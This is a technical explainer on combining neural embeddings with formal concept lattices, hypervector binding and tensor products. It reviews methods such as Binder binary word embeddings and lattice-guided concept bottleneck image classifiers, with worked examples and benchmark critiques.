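# Combining learned embeddings with concept lattices and hypervectors in neural networks

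## Embeddings, concept lattices and hypervectors

A neural network turns each word, image or other input into an embedding, a vector of real numbers that it learns to assign during training. A symbolic system works with discrete items, such as names, rules, tables and trees, that a program can order, combine and take apart exactly. Researchers have tried to combine the strengths of both since the late 1980s, and concept lattices and hypervectors recur in these attempts. A concept lattice is a hierarchy of concepts derived mechanically from a table of objects and their attributes. A hypervector is a very long vector, usually random, that represents a symbol or a structure and can be combined algebraically with others to represent larger structures.

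### Similarity and structure

During training, inputs that call for similar treatment tend to end up with similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a good embedding of animals, sparrow would be close to penguin, and much of what the network has learned about sparrows would carry over to penguins without anybody writing a rule. Noise does limited damage because a small disturbance leaves a vector among roughly the same neighbours. Embeddings are a kind of distributed representation, in which many components represent each object and each component helps represent many objects. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and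 colleagues, 2021) lists graded similarity and tolerance of noise among the advantages of such representations.

Exact structure is harder to get out of such a vector. A single component usually means nothing on its own, so there is usually no one number for "has wings". Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show that sparrows are a kind of bird rather than the reverse. Adding vectors also loses the information about which properties belong to which object. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) gives the example of a red circle and a blue triangle. If each object is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, the two objects together have the same sum as a red triangle and a blue circle.

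Symbols have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A program can store the pairs (red, circle) and (blue, triangle) together and return either one intact, and it can nest pairs inside pairs until it runs out of memory. But two symbols are either the same or different, with no degrees of similarity. Without further rules, a program treats a sparrow as no more similar to a penguin than to a chair. Comparing two symbolic structures means matching them piece by piece, which soon becomes intractable as they grow, and one wrong symbol can ruin the result. A symbolic system also needs some way to extract its symbols from pixels or text.

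In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to neural networks as models of the mind because their representations lack structure. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts have parts that can change places, but hard to explain if each thought is an unstructured pattern of activity. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could get such parts by implementing a symbolic machine, but argued that the symbolic machine would then provide the explanation.

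Current language models easily tell those two sentences apart, so the objection no longer holds as a prediction of what networks can do. It is still somewhat relevant to how they do it. There is no standard operation for extracting the subject of a sentence from its embedding, and a method that works for John and the girl may not work for a sentence unlike anything in the training data.

### Formal concept analysis

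A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, led by Wille and including Bernhard Ganter, developed formal concept analysis in the early 1980s. The field builds on lattice theory, the mathematics of certain ordered sets, which Garrett Birkhoff and others developed in the 1930s. It began with Wille's 1982 paper *Restructuring Lattice Theory* (reprinted as Wille, 2009). Wille wanted to interpret lattice theory "as concretely as possible" so that people outside mathematics could use it.

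The raw material is a formal context. It has three ingredients: a set G of objects, a set M of attributes, and a relation I that links an object to each attribute it has. In practice it is a table with crosses in it. Four animals and four attributes make a small one:

| | wings | flies | eggs | mammal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | × | × | × | |
| penguin | × | | × | |
| bat | × | × | | × |
| dog | | | | × |

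Two derivation operators, both written with a prime, map sets of objects to sets of attributes and back. For a set of objects A, the set A′ contains the attributes that every object in A has. For a set of attributes B, the set B′ contains the objects that have every attribute in B. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A, where A is the concept's extent and B is its intent. For example, {sparrow, bat}′ = {wings, flies} and {wings, flies}′ = {sparrow, bat}, so these two sets form a formal concept.

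Most sets of objects fail the test. For example, the only attribute that the penguin and the bat share is wings, and {wings}′ = {sparrow, penguin, bat}, so the round trip adds the sparrow. Any set of attributes in this table that fits both the penguin and the bat also fits the sparrow, so no concept has just those two as its extent. A second round trip would add nothing, because applying the two operators in turn to a set of objects always gives the extent of a concept.

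There is a simple way to find all the concepts of a small context. Every extent is an intersection of some of the table's columns, where the intersection of no columns at all counts as the full set of objects. Four columns give sixteen possible selections, and here those sixteen produce only eight different extents:

| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| sparrow, penguin, bat, dog | (none) |
| sparrow, penguin, bat | wings |
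| bat, dog | mammal |
| sparrow, bat | wings, flies |
| sparrow, penguin | wings, eggs |
| sparrow | wings, flies, eggs |
| bat | wings, flies, mammal |
| (none) | wings, flies, eggs, mammal |

No concept contains only the penguin, because the sparrow has all of the penguin's attributes. The same is true of the dog, because the bat has all of the dog's attributes.

One concept lies below another, (A₁, B₁) ≤ (A₂, B₂), when A₁ is a subset of A₂, or equivalently when B₂ is a subset of B₁. The lower concept has fewer objects and more attributes. Wille (1984), in *Line Diagrams of Hierarchical Concept Systems*, states the central result that the concepts of any fixed context form a complete lattice under this order. Any collection of concepts therefore has a meet, the most general concept below them all, and a join, the most specific concept above them all.

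The extent of a meet is the intersection of the two concepts' extents, and its intent is the set of attributes shared by every object in that intersection. For the wings concept and the mammal concept, {sparrow, penguin, bat} ∩ {bat, dog} = {bat}, and {bat}′ = {wings, flies, mammal}, so the meet is the bat concept. Its intent includes "flies", which is in neither of the original intents, because the only winged mammal in the table flies.

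A join works the other way round, by intersecting the intents and deriving the extent from the result. The sparrow concept has the intent {wings, flies, eggs} and the mammal concept has the intent {mammal}. Their intersection is empty, and every animal satisfies an empty set of attributes, so the join is the top concept, which contains all four animals. It includes the penguin, which was in neither extent, because the sparrow, the bat and the dog have no attribute in common and no smaller concept contains all three.

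A lattice of this kind also yields exact implications. In this context, laying eggs implies having wings, and being a winged mammal implies flying. The general rule is that the attributes in B imply those in C when B′ is a subset of C′. An implication of this sort has no exceptions within the table and no authority outside it. (Egg-laying mammals will cause trouble below.)

A missing cross does not count as an attribute, so flightless animals form no concept here unless someone adds a column for "does not fly". Each cell either has a cross or doesn't, whereas a neural network's embeddings consist of real numbers. The usual way to convert these numbers into crosses is to use an attribute direction, a direction in embedding space along which objects with an attribute separate from objects without it. Measuring each object along the direction for "wings" and choosing a cut-off gives one column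 of crosses. The choice of cut-off affects the whole lattice, and the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the size of the table.

### Hypervectors

A concept lattice orders categories but has no built-in way to describe a particular scene, such as one with a red circle on the left and a blue triangle on the right. Vector symbolic architectures address this with hypervectors and a few operations on them. The field is also called hyperdimensional computing. In 2002, the linguist Ray Jackendoff asked how a brain could represent two things of the same kind at once, such as a little star and a big star, and still keep them distinct. Gayler (2004) proposed these architectures as the answer in *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience*.

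Hypervectors can be binary, real or complex. Bipolar hypervectors, whose entries are +1 or −1, are the easiest to calculate with. The designer gives each symbol a vector of D entries, with D in the thousands, and picks +1 or −1 for each entry independently and with equal probability, without any training. This is useful because two such vectors are almost certain to be nearly orthogonal. Their cosine is the average of D products, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The sum of those products has mean 0 and standard deviation √D, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D, which is 0.01 at D = 10,000.

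Kanerva (2009), in *Hyperdimensional Computing*, gives the same fact for strings of 10,000 bits. Two random strings differ in about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of 50. The chance that they differ in fewer than 4,700, which corresponds to a cosine above 0.06, is less than one in a billion. A space of D dimensions has only D exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with D. Random hypervectors therefore behave like symbols in that each is similar only to itself, and a designer who needs another symbol can draw another random vector and expect it to be unrelated to the others.

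**Bundling** adds hypervectors. The sum of k random hypervectors has a cosine of about 1/√k with each of them: 0.71 for two, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten. Each member therefore remains detectable in the sum, so bundling can represent a set. However, a set doesn't record which members belong together, as Plate's coloured shapes show.

**Binding** supplies that information. For bipolar vectors it is component-wise multiplication, written ⊗. The result a⊗b resembles neither a nor b. Each component squared is 1, so multiplying by a again recovers b, an operation called **unbinding** and written a⊗(a⊗b) = b. Binding also preserves similarity between fillers. If the cosine between crimson and red were 0.8, the cosine between colour⊗crimson and colour⊗red would also be exactly 0.8.

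With these operations a red circle becomes the single vector

s = colour⊗red + shape⊗circle.

Colour and shape are roles here, and red and circle are the fillers of those roles. All four have their own random hypervector. To find out the colour, multiply s by the colour vector:

colour⊗s = red + colour⊗shape⊗circle.

The first term is the answer. The second is a product of three unrelated vectors, so it looks like one more random vector. The literature calls it crosstalk, meaning noise that comes from the other items in the same sum. Eight components are far too few for real use, but they are enough to follow the arithmetic:

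| Vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| red | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| colour⊗red | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| shape | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| circle | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| shape⊗circle | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| s | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
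| colour⊗s | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |

In the last row, half of the components cancel to zero, and the other half have the same sign as red. The dot product of that row with red is 8, the row has length √8 and red has length 4, so the cosine is 8/(4√8) = 0.71. The same calculation works at full size. The dot product with red is about D, red has length √D, and the sum of two nearly orthogonal vectors has length about √(2D), so the cosine is again about 1/√2. The cosine with any other colour is around 0, give or take 0.01.

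**Cleanup** recovers red from the noisy result by comparing it with every entry in a codebook, the list of known hypervectors, and returning the nearest one. Here red is clearly the nearest, with a cosine of 0.71 against 0.01. A record with more pairs has a smaller gap. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware*, describe a record for the United States with three pairs, for the country's name, capital and currency. Unbinding any one role from that record gives a vector whose cosine with the right filler is about 0.58.

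Plate explains that one vector can hold several others of the same length because it only has to store enough information to pick out the right entries from the codebook, not to reconstruct them. With 1,024 items in the codebook, three pairs take slightly less than 2 × 3 × log₂ 1,024 = 60 bits, and Plate reports that random vectors with 512 elements store that much comfortably. The fine detail is all in the codebook, so a system without the right entry cannot recover the item.

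Roles do not settle every question of what belongs to what. Add the record of a blue triangle to the record of a red circle and the result is

colour⊗red + shape⊗circle + colour⊗blue + shape⊗triangle,

which is also the sum of the records for a red triangle and a blue circle. Plate's remedy is to bind each object as a whole to a vector of its own, such as one for "left" and one for "right", before adding. Order needs similar care. Since a⊗b equals b⊗a, multiplication alone cannot tell first from second, and many systems mark position by shuffling a vector's components with a fixed permutation, once for the first place in a sequence, twice for the second and so on. The algebra represents whatever structure the designer thought to encode.

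### Tensor products

Hypervector binding has an older and more exact relative. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, began the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The first step is to break a structure down into roles and fillers. The string "aba" has three roles, one for each position, with the fillers a, b and a. Each filler gets a vector f and each role gets a vector r. Their tensor product is the table of all products of a component of f with a component of r, which one can write as the matrix f rᵀ. The tensor product representation of the whole structure is the sum of these matrices over all its pairs:

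T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ.

Unbinding is a matrix multiplication. If the role vectors have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal, then T rⱼ = f₁(r₁·rⱼ) + … + fₙ(rₙ·rⱼ) recovers fⱼ without noise, because all the other terms are zero. The role vectors don't have to be orthogonal, though. As long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others, there are unbinding vectors u₁, …, uₙ with rᵢ·uⱼ equal to 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, and T uⱼ = fⱼ exactly. The vectors don't have to be random either, so a network can learn both the roles and the fillers.

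The drawback is that the representations become large. A filler and a role with 1,000 components each produce a matrix with a million entries. If that matrix is then used as a filler in a larger structure, the next level has a billion entries. The role vectors also need at least n components each for n of them to be linearly independent.

Hypervector binding gets rid of the growth by compressing the table of products to a fixed length. Component-wise multiplication keeps only its diagonal, where the first component of one vector meets the first component of the other, the second meets the second, and so on. Plate's own system uses circular convolution, which keeps something of every entry by adding the table up along its wrapped-around diagonals:

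zⱼ = Σₖ bₖ a₍ⱼ₋ₖ mod D₎.

With D = 3, for example, z₀ = b₀a₀ + b₁a₂ + b₂a₁. The nine products are summed into three numbers, so the bound vector has the same length as the vectors it combines and can itself become a filler, to any depth. But unbinding from a sum is no longer exact, and cleanup has to remove the noise. In their survey, Kleyko and colleagues recommend thinking of the whole field as tensor products projected into a space with fewer dimensions.

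### Kinds of generalisation

The main practical hope for these methods is out-of-distribution generalisation, which means correct behaviour on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. Ordinary tests use held-out examples from the same source as the training set, so a network can pass them by relying on associations that fail elsewhere. But "out of distribution" covers several different situations, and exact structure helps with some far more than others. Suppose a network has trained on pictures of coloured shapes.

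A network trained on pictures of red squares and blue circles may be tested on red circles, a new combination of familiar features. This is similar to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". In theory, binding handles such cases well, because colour⊗red + shape⊗circle can be computed from its four vectors even if it has never been computed before. The network still has to recognise the colour and the shape separately, and the algebra doesn't ensure that it will.

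Adding an object can change the structure of a concept lattice. If a platypus, with the attributes eggs and mammal, is added to the table of animals, the lattice grows from eight concepts to ten because no earlier animal had both attributes. The implication from eggs to wings also fails, since a platypus has no wings. An ostrich, with wings and eggs, would leave the structure unchanged because its row is the same as the penguin's. In general, the structure stays the same only if the new object's attribute set is already the full attribute set of a concept in the lattice.

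A test may include a value that was missing from training, such as a purple shape when the training set had no purple. Kanerva would assign purple a new random vector, which the rest of the system could immediately use in bindings. But nothing connects purple pixels to that vector until someone trains or programs the connection. A learned embedding may do better because it could place purple between red and blue.

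A network may be tested on longer structures than it was trained on, such as pictures with ten objects after training on pictures with two, or strings of twenty symbols after training on strings of ten. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the underlying capacity productivity. It depends heavily on how the system represents roles. A system that has learned a separate role vector for each of ten positions has no vector for the eleventh, but one that encodes position with a fixed permutation can apply the permutation again. The formula then extends to any length, although crosstalk grows with length. Unbinding a role from a record with twenty role-filler pairs gives a vector whose cosine with the right filler is only 0.22.

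*Noisy inputs.* The scenes are of a familiar kind, but the images contain static or some components of a vector are wrong. Hypervectors tolerate many wrong components. Kanerva gives the example of two related 10,000-bit vectors that differ in 2,500 places. Changing a third of the bits of one vector at random leaves it 3,333 bits from its original and about 4,166 from the other vector, a difference of 17 standard deviations, so cleanup would almost never confuse them. This calculation assumes that the errors are random and independent. Static on an image, however, passes through a network before it affects the hypervector, and it may cause the network to assign high confidence to the wrong colour.

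A good result on one of these is weak evidence of good results on the rest. For example, a system with ten objects can be nearly immune to random bit errors but unable to represent an eleventh object.

### Three ways to join the parts

The most direct option is to build the structure in from the start, so that it constrains training. A designer can require word embeddings to respect a given concept order, train an image classifier on one level of a lattice after another, or include binding and unbinding among a network's operations. The built-in structure can help or hurt, so the designer has to know in advance which structure the task needs.

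Another approach keeps learned embeddings and hypervectors in separate systems and translates between them. In 1995, Plate suggested training a separate memory to map perceptual vectors to suitable hypervectors. This was a reply to critics who had observed that vectors from sensory equipment rarely look like independent random numbers, which convolution needs. More recent work puts hypervectors between a vision network and a program that reasons about the rules of a visual puzzle, or converts a language model's internal states into hypervectors and back. The symbolic part of such a system can be exact, but errors in the translation limit the quality of its results.

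The remaining option is to look for the structure in a network that nobody designed to have it. An analyst can threshold a language model's embeddings along attribute directions and compute the resulting lattice, or fit a tensor product representation to a trained network's internal vectors and measure how closely it matches. A close match does not prove that the network uses this structure, because a flexible enough set of roles can fit vectors that the network uses in some other way. A stronger test is to replace the network's own vectors with the fitted ones and check whether its output stays the same.

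## Binary word embeddings that follow a concept lattice: the Binder method

The simplest way to build a concept order into embeddings is to make every component binary. *BINDER* (Gyurek, Talukder and Al Hasan, 2024) does this for words. Each word gets a string of bits, and one word falls under another if it has a 1 wherever the other word has a 1. Two earlier attempts to bring formal concept analysis into neural networks help explain the choice of binary components. One was exact but involved no learning, while the other used learning and was far from exact.

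### Closure operators in a network

Both attempts concern the closure of a set of attributes B, written B″, which is the set of attributes shared by every object that has all the attributes in B. In the table of animals, the closure of {eggs} is {wings, eggs}, because the sparrow and the penguin lay eggs and both have wings. The intents of a concept lattice are exactly the attribute sets that closure leaves unchanged, so a network that computes closures represents the whole lattice.

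In *Encoding Closure Operators into Neural Networks*, Rudolph (2007) designed such a network. It has an input neuron for each attribute, a hidden neuron for each object and an output neuron for each attribute. The connection between an attribute and an object has weight 0 if the object has the attribute and −1 if it doesn't. A hidden or output neuron is active only if its total input is above −0.5, so one active connection with weight −1 switches it off. With "eggs" as the input, the neurons for the bat and the dog switch off and those for the sparrow and the penguin stay on. The penguin neuron then switches off "flies", and both bird neurons switch off "mammal", which leaves "wings" and "eggs" active.

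One pass always gives the full closure, whereas an older design with one neuron per implication could need several passes. But Rudolph copies the weights from the table, so nothing is learned. The idea was to install known rules this way and then train the network on examples, but the 2007 paper does not include that training. A designer who starts from rules must first convert them into a table, and Rudolph's method for doing so lists the entire lattice, which can have 2ⁿ elements for n attributes.

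Dürrschnabel, Hanika and Stubbemann (2019), in *FCA2VEC*, wanted to learn the closure operator and to fit it into two or three dimensions, so that people could look at the result. They started from word2vec, a well-known method for learning word embeddings. Its network is a linear map into a small space and a linear map back out, followed by a step that turns the outputs into probabilities. They proved that the linear part cannot represent every closure operator, even with a constant added to each output. Their counterexample has three objects and three attributes:

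| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | | × | × |
| b | × | | × |
| c | | × | |

Write each set of attributes as three bits. The closure of 000 is 000, and the closure of 001 is 001. No object has both attribute 1 and attribute 2, so the closure of 110 is 111, and 111 is its own closure. Any linear map plus a constant satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0), so

f(111) = f(110) + f(001) − f(000).

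The third position of the right-hand side is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, but the closure of 111 has a 1 there. The map counts attribute 3 twice, once because attributes 1 and 2 imply it and once because it was in the input.

A threshold on the outputs would solve the problem here by treating the 2 as a 1, but it would not always be enough. Suppose that p and q together imply x, and that r and s together also imply x. The output for x must then be on for {p, q} and {r, s} but off for {p, r} and {q, s}. The first two inputs add up to the same vector as the last two, so no linear function can be above the threshold for the first two and below it for the last two. Rudolph's network avoids this problem because its hidden neurons have thresholds too.

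Dürrschnabel and colleagues also tried training a network with a linear bottleneck of two or three dimensions. It memorised its examples after about 20 passes through the data but failed on unseen attribute sets. They then trained a nonlinear network for a looser goal, which was to place two attribute sets close together when their closures differ in few attributes. They tested it on a standard table of 8,124 mushrooms. In three dimensions, two concepts were 0.13 apart on average if one was directly above the other, and 0.49 apart otherwise. Distance therefore helps in guessing which concepts are neighbours, but not which of two neighbours is more general.

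### How Binder finds its bits

In Binder, "a is a b" holds when a has a 1 in every position where b has a 1. Each bit acts as an unnamed property, and a specific word has all the properties of the more general words above it. If sparrow has all of bird's bits and bird has all of animal's, then sparrow has all of animal's too. The relation fails if b has a 1 in even one position where a has a 0. The table of words and bits is a formal context whose attributes are learned in training.

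A trivial way to get such vectors is to give every word its own bit plus the bits of everything above it. For the 82,114 nouns that Gyurek and colleagues take from WordNet, a large English dictionary organised by meaning, each vector would need 82,114 bits. The hard part is compressing this to the 128 bits that Binder uses.

The training data are known is-a pairs, together with negative pairs made by replacing one word of a true pair at random. The loss increases by α for each bit that violates a true pair and by β for each negative pair that the bits wrongly encode as true. Without the negative pairs, setting every bit to zero would give zero loss.

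Gradient descent works by changing each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A bit can't change slightly, and a loss that counts mistakes has no useful slope. Binder instead calculates Δ, the amount by which the loss would fall if one particular bit flipped and everything else stayed the same. It does this for every bit of every word, and then flips each bit at random with probability

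max(0, ½ tanh(2(rΔ + b))),

where r = 0.008 and b = 0.01. The function tanh levels off at 1, so no bit has more than an even chance of flipping. The small constant b gives a bit with Δ = 0 a 1% chance, which can help the search to leave a dead end.

Suppose bird = 1100, sparrow = 1010 and bat = 1001, and the training data include "a sparrow is a bird" and the negative pair "a bat is a bird". The second bit violates the sparrow pair. Setting it to 1 in sparrow would remove the violation, so Δ = α. Setting it to 0 in bird would also remove the violation, but it would make bat count as a bird, so Δ = α − β. With α = 25 and β = 10, which Gyurek and colleagues used in one experiment, sparrow's bit flips with probability 0.20 and bird's with probability 0.13. The search then recalculates these values and repeats, for up to 10,000 rounds.

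Gyurek and colleagues prove that flipping one bit at a time, with b = 0, ends at a point where no single flip would help. That version would be very slow. The algorithm they ran flips many bits at once, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### Meets, joins and impossible concepts

Gyurek and colleagues illustrate the logic with a small table of six-bit vectors:

| Word | Bits |
|---|---|
| flying | 100000 |
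| vehicle | 001000 |
| airplane | 111000 |
| helicopter | 101100 |
| shoe | 000010 |
| men's shoe | 000110 |
| women's shoe | 000011 |

The meet of two words has the properties of both, so its vector is the bitwise OR of theirs. For flying and vehicle this gives 101000. No word in the table has that vector, but airplane and helicopter both fall under it, so it works as "flying vehicle". The join has only the properties the two words share, so its vector is the bitwise AND. For the men's shoe and the women's shoe this gives 000010, which is shoe. For flying and vehicle it gives 000000, which is above everything and carries no information about either word.

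The meet of shoe and vehicle is 001010, and no word has both of those bits. Gyurek and colleagues call such a meet "impossible" and read it as saying that nothing is both a shoe and a vehicle. It may only mean that the vocabulary lacks the word. (Roller skates come close.)

The match with a concept lattice is exact for joins, because the intersection of two intents is always an intent, but looser for meets. In the table of animals, the OR of wings and mammal lacks "flies", which belongs to the intent of their meet. The true intent is the closure of the OR, which Rudolph's network computes. For shoe and vehicle, the closure has all six bits and is the intent of the bottom concept.

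The bits also don't always mean anything. In the table above, helicopter and men's shoe share the fourth bit, so their join is 000100, a category that contains both. Gyurek and colleagues saw the same when they trained Binder on 15 words with eight bits. One bit could be read as "has life", but another was shared by man, girl and San Juan.

### Binder against continuous embeddings

Real-valued vectors that preserve the order of a taxonomy date back at least to Clarke's *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language an Algebraic Framework* (2007). Binder is most similar to order embeddings, which Vendrov and colleagues introduced in 2015. An order embedding gives each word a list of non-negative numbers, and "a is a b" requires each of a's numbers to be at least as large as the corresponding number for b. Binder is the special case where the numbers are 0 or 1. Box embeddings give each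 word a rectangular region that should contain the regions of more specific words. Hyperbolic embeddings use a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits trees. One version gives each word a cone that should contain everything below it in the taxonomy.

All three keep continuous values, so they can use some form of gradient descent and could in principle be trained together with a larger network. Binder contains no neural network, and its search produces no gradient that could be used to train one. But with 100 components per word, it stores the WordNet nouns in 2.36 MB, compared with at least 34 MB for order and hyperbolic embeddings and up to 67 MB for boxes.

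The main test is link prediction. Training includes every direct link, such as sparrow to bird and bird to animal, plus 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the implied links, such as sparrow to animal. The test asks about other implied links, mixed with ten false pairs for each true one. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted links that are true) and recall (the share of true links that the method finds). Gyurek and colleagues compared Binder with nine other methods on six datasets:

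| Dataset | Direct links | Implied links | Binder, 0% | Best rival, 0% | Binder, 50% | Best rival, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2,616 | 1,692 | 98.6 | 88.5 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Music | 3,920 | 2,608 | 92.1 | 64.4 | 93.8 | 97.3 |
| Animals | 4,051 | 25,744 | 99.0 | 50.7 | 99.9 | 90.7 |
| Shwartz Lex | 5,566 | 7,940 | 99.9 | 46.6 | 99.9 | 79.2 |
| Shwartz Random | 13,740 | 42,437 | 99.5 | 34.0 | 99.9 | 85.0 |
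| WordNet nouns | 84,363 | 576,764 | 98.6 | 29.0 | 99.6 | 61.2 |

Calling every pair a link would score 16.7, so the rivals' scores on WordNet at 0% are poor. A likely reason is that small errors accumulate. If each direct link holds only approximately, a chain of ten may not hold at all, whereas exact inclusion carries over any number of steps. Binder's settings also strongly favor exactness. In most of the link-prediction runs, α was 25,000 or more, so any flip that would repair a known link had a nearly even chance of happening.

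However, the test is easy because every implied link follows from the direct links, all of which are in the training data. An ordinary program could score 100 by following those links upwards, without learning anything. *Geometry-Aware Hyperbolic Residual-Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar check on a different WordNet split, where composing known links without a model reached roughly 80% recall within the top ten guesses. Binder's result is therefore good evidence that 128 bits can store a large hierarchy almost exactly, but weak evidence that the method generalises in any broader sense. Binder also can't place new words in the hierarchy, because a word gets a vector only if it appears in the training pairs.

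Some competing methods may also perform better than the table suggests. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2025) reports a very similar test on WordNet nouns that did not include Binder. With half of the implied links in training, order embeddings scored 84.1 and hyperbolic cones 93.8, where Gyurek and colleagues had reported 28.2 and 57.8. The best method reached 97.0, close to Binder's 99.6. With no implied links in training, the best score was only 53.4, so Binder probably keeps its large advantage in that case but loses most of it when more links are available.

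When trained on all the links in a hierarchy, direct and implied, Binder reproduces the hierarchy less accurately than box embeddings do. On WordNet it scored 93.3, against 100 and 99.96 for two kinds of box embedding. The test covers all 6.7 billion ordered pairs of nouns, so one false link per 100,000 unrelated pairs would lower a perfect score to about 95. Gyurek and colleagues suggest that Binder's limited capacity protects it from overfitting, but they don't test that explanation separately.

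### Later algebraic embeddings

Moreira and colleagues represent each concept as a subspace, meaning all the weighted sums of a set of vectors, with broader concepts having more dimensions. "And" is the intersection of two subspaces, "or" is their span, and "not" is everything at right angles to a subspace. Binder has no real equivalent of "not", since flipping all of a word's bits doesn't give the vector of its negation. The number of dimensions is a whole number, which causes the same trouble for gradient descent as Binder's bits. Moreira and colleagues avoid this by giving each direction a weight between 0 and 1, which makes the logic approximate.

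*Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over F2* (Miyashita, 2026) uses a similar trick to turn a language model's internal vectors into 2,048 bits. The bits take values between 0 and 1 during training and become exactly 0 or 1 afterwards. After training on 42 pairs, the best of ten set-ups classified 14 of 15 new pairs correctly. The test is very small, and answering "yes" every time would get nine right. The training rule also pushes the specific concept's bits to lie inside the general concept's, while the test score measures the reverse, so it isn't clear which order the bits encode.

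*Rule embeddings via lattice geometry*, an undated research plan, proposes *Rule2Vec*, which embeds the implications of a lattice instead of its concepts. In its worked example about planets, one rule is that a planet with no moon is small and near the sun. The vector for a rule has three blocks: the premise as bits, the attributes that closure adds to the premise, and the premise's overlap with each of the basic intents that generate the lattice. With seven attributes and seven basic intents, the vector has 21 numbers.

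The first two blocks always add up to the closure because the second is defined as the closure minus the premise. The vectors are not trained, and a program has to compute the closure before it can write the vector. The more interesting claim, that rules with nearby vectors are also logically close, is still a conjecture, and the evidence for it is a plot of ten rules.

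## Training an image classifier level by level with a concept lattice

Binder learns a hierarchy of words without a neural network, so it cannot classify images. For that task, the lattice has to shape a network that gradient descent can train. In an early attempt in 2017, Kuznetsov and colleagues copied the lattice into the network's architecture. *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (Kwuida and Ignatov, 2021) describes this work as an architecture search meant to avoid overfitting and make the model easier to interpret. In *LatticeNN*, Marquer (2020) tried the reverse by training networks to produce a lattice from a table.

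*Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) introduces FoCA-CBM, which leaves the architecture of a standard image network almost unchanged. The lattice only determines what different parts of the network learn to predict.

### Concept bottleneck models

"CBM" stands for concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied systematically in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. "Concept" here means a single attribute, such as black wings, not a formal concept. The model has the form f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into one score per attribute and f predicts the class from those scores alone. In one experiment, the model identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes.

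A user can inspect the attribute scores and correct them, which is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays, using a model that graded arthritis from 0 to 3 based on ten attributes such as bone spurs. Replacing two predicted attributes with a radiologist's values cut the root mean square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

There are three ways to train such a model. Independent training fits f to the true attributes. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's outputs. Joint training fits both at once, with a weight that balances attribute errors against class errors. On the birds, the error rate was 19.9% with joint training, 24.0% with independent training, and 17.5% for a standard network without attributes.

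These models place all their attributes in one layer near the end of the network. But image networks tend to learn generic features such as texture in their early layers and class-specific ones later. Vemuri and colleagues therefore train the network to predict general attributes in early layers and specific ones in later layers, using a concept lattice to decide which attributes are general and which are specific.

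### From the table to the training targets

The objects of the formal context are classes. AwA2 has 50 animal classes and 85 attributes chosen by experts. CIFAR100 and ImageNet100 have 100 classes each and 700 attributes generated by the language model GPT-3. Attributes belong to classes, not individual images, so every photograph of a white stork counts as having "long red legs", even if water hides them.

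A program computes the lattice and gives each formal concept a level, counted upwards from the bottom. Each level i then supplies two kinds of training target:

- The attribute set Mᵢ is the union of all intents at that level.
- The class group Gᵢ(y) is the union of all extents at that level that contain the class y.

The next step is to match levels to parts of the network. The main experiments use a ResNet, a common image network with four blocks of layers. For each block j, Vemuri and colleagues sort the block's outputs for the training images into n clusters, where n is the number of classes. They then count the different classes in each cluster and take the average:

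Dⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ |Y(Kₖ)|,

where Y(Kₖ) is the set of classes with at least one image in cluster k. This "class-cluster density" is high when a block mixes many classes together. The corresponding number for a lattice level, D̄ᵢ, is the average number of classes in its extents. Each level goes to the earliest block with Dⱼ ≤ D̄ᵢ. A level whose concepts contain four classes on average would go to the first block whose clusters mix four or fewer.

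At each chosen block, a small layer qⱼ computes a raw score for every attribute in Mᵢ, and a classifier turns those scores into a list of class scores sⱼ. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. Vemuri and colleagues use it to let earlier predictions narrow later ones:

ŝⱼ = sⱼ · σ(sⱼ₋₁),

where j − 1 refers to the previous block with a lattice level. The loss has three parts:

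L = α Σⱼ BCE(attributes) + β Σⱼ BCE(class groups) + CE(class).

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which penalises each yes/no prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. CE applies the same penalty to the final choice of a single class. The weights α and β are both 0.01 in the most accurate models.

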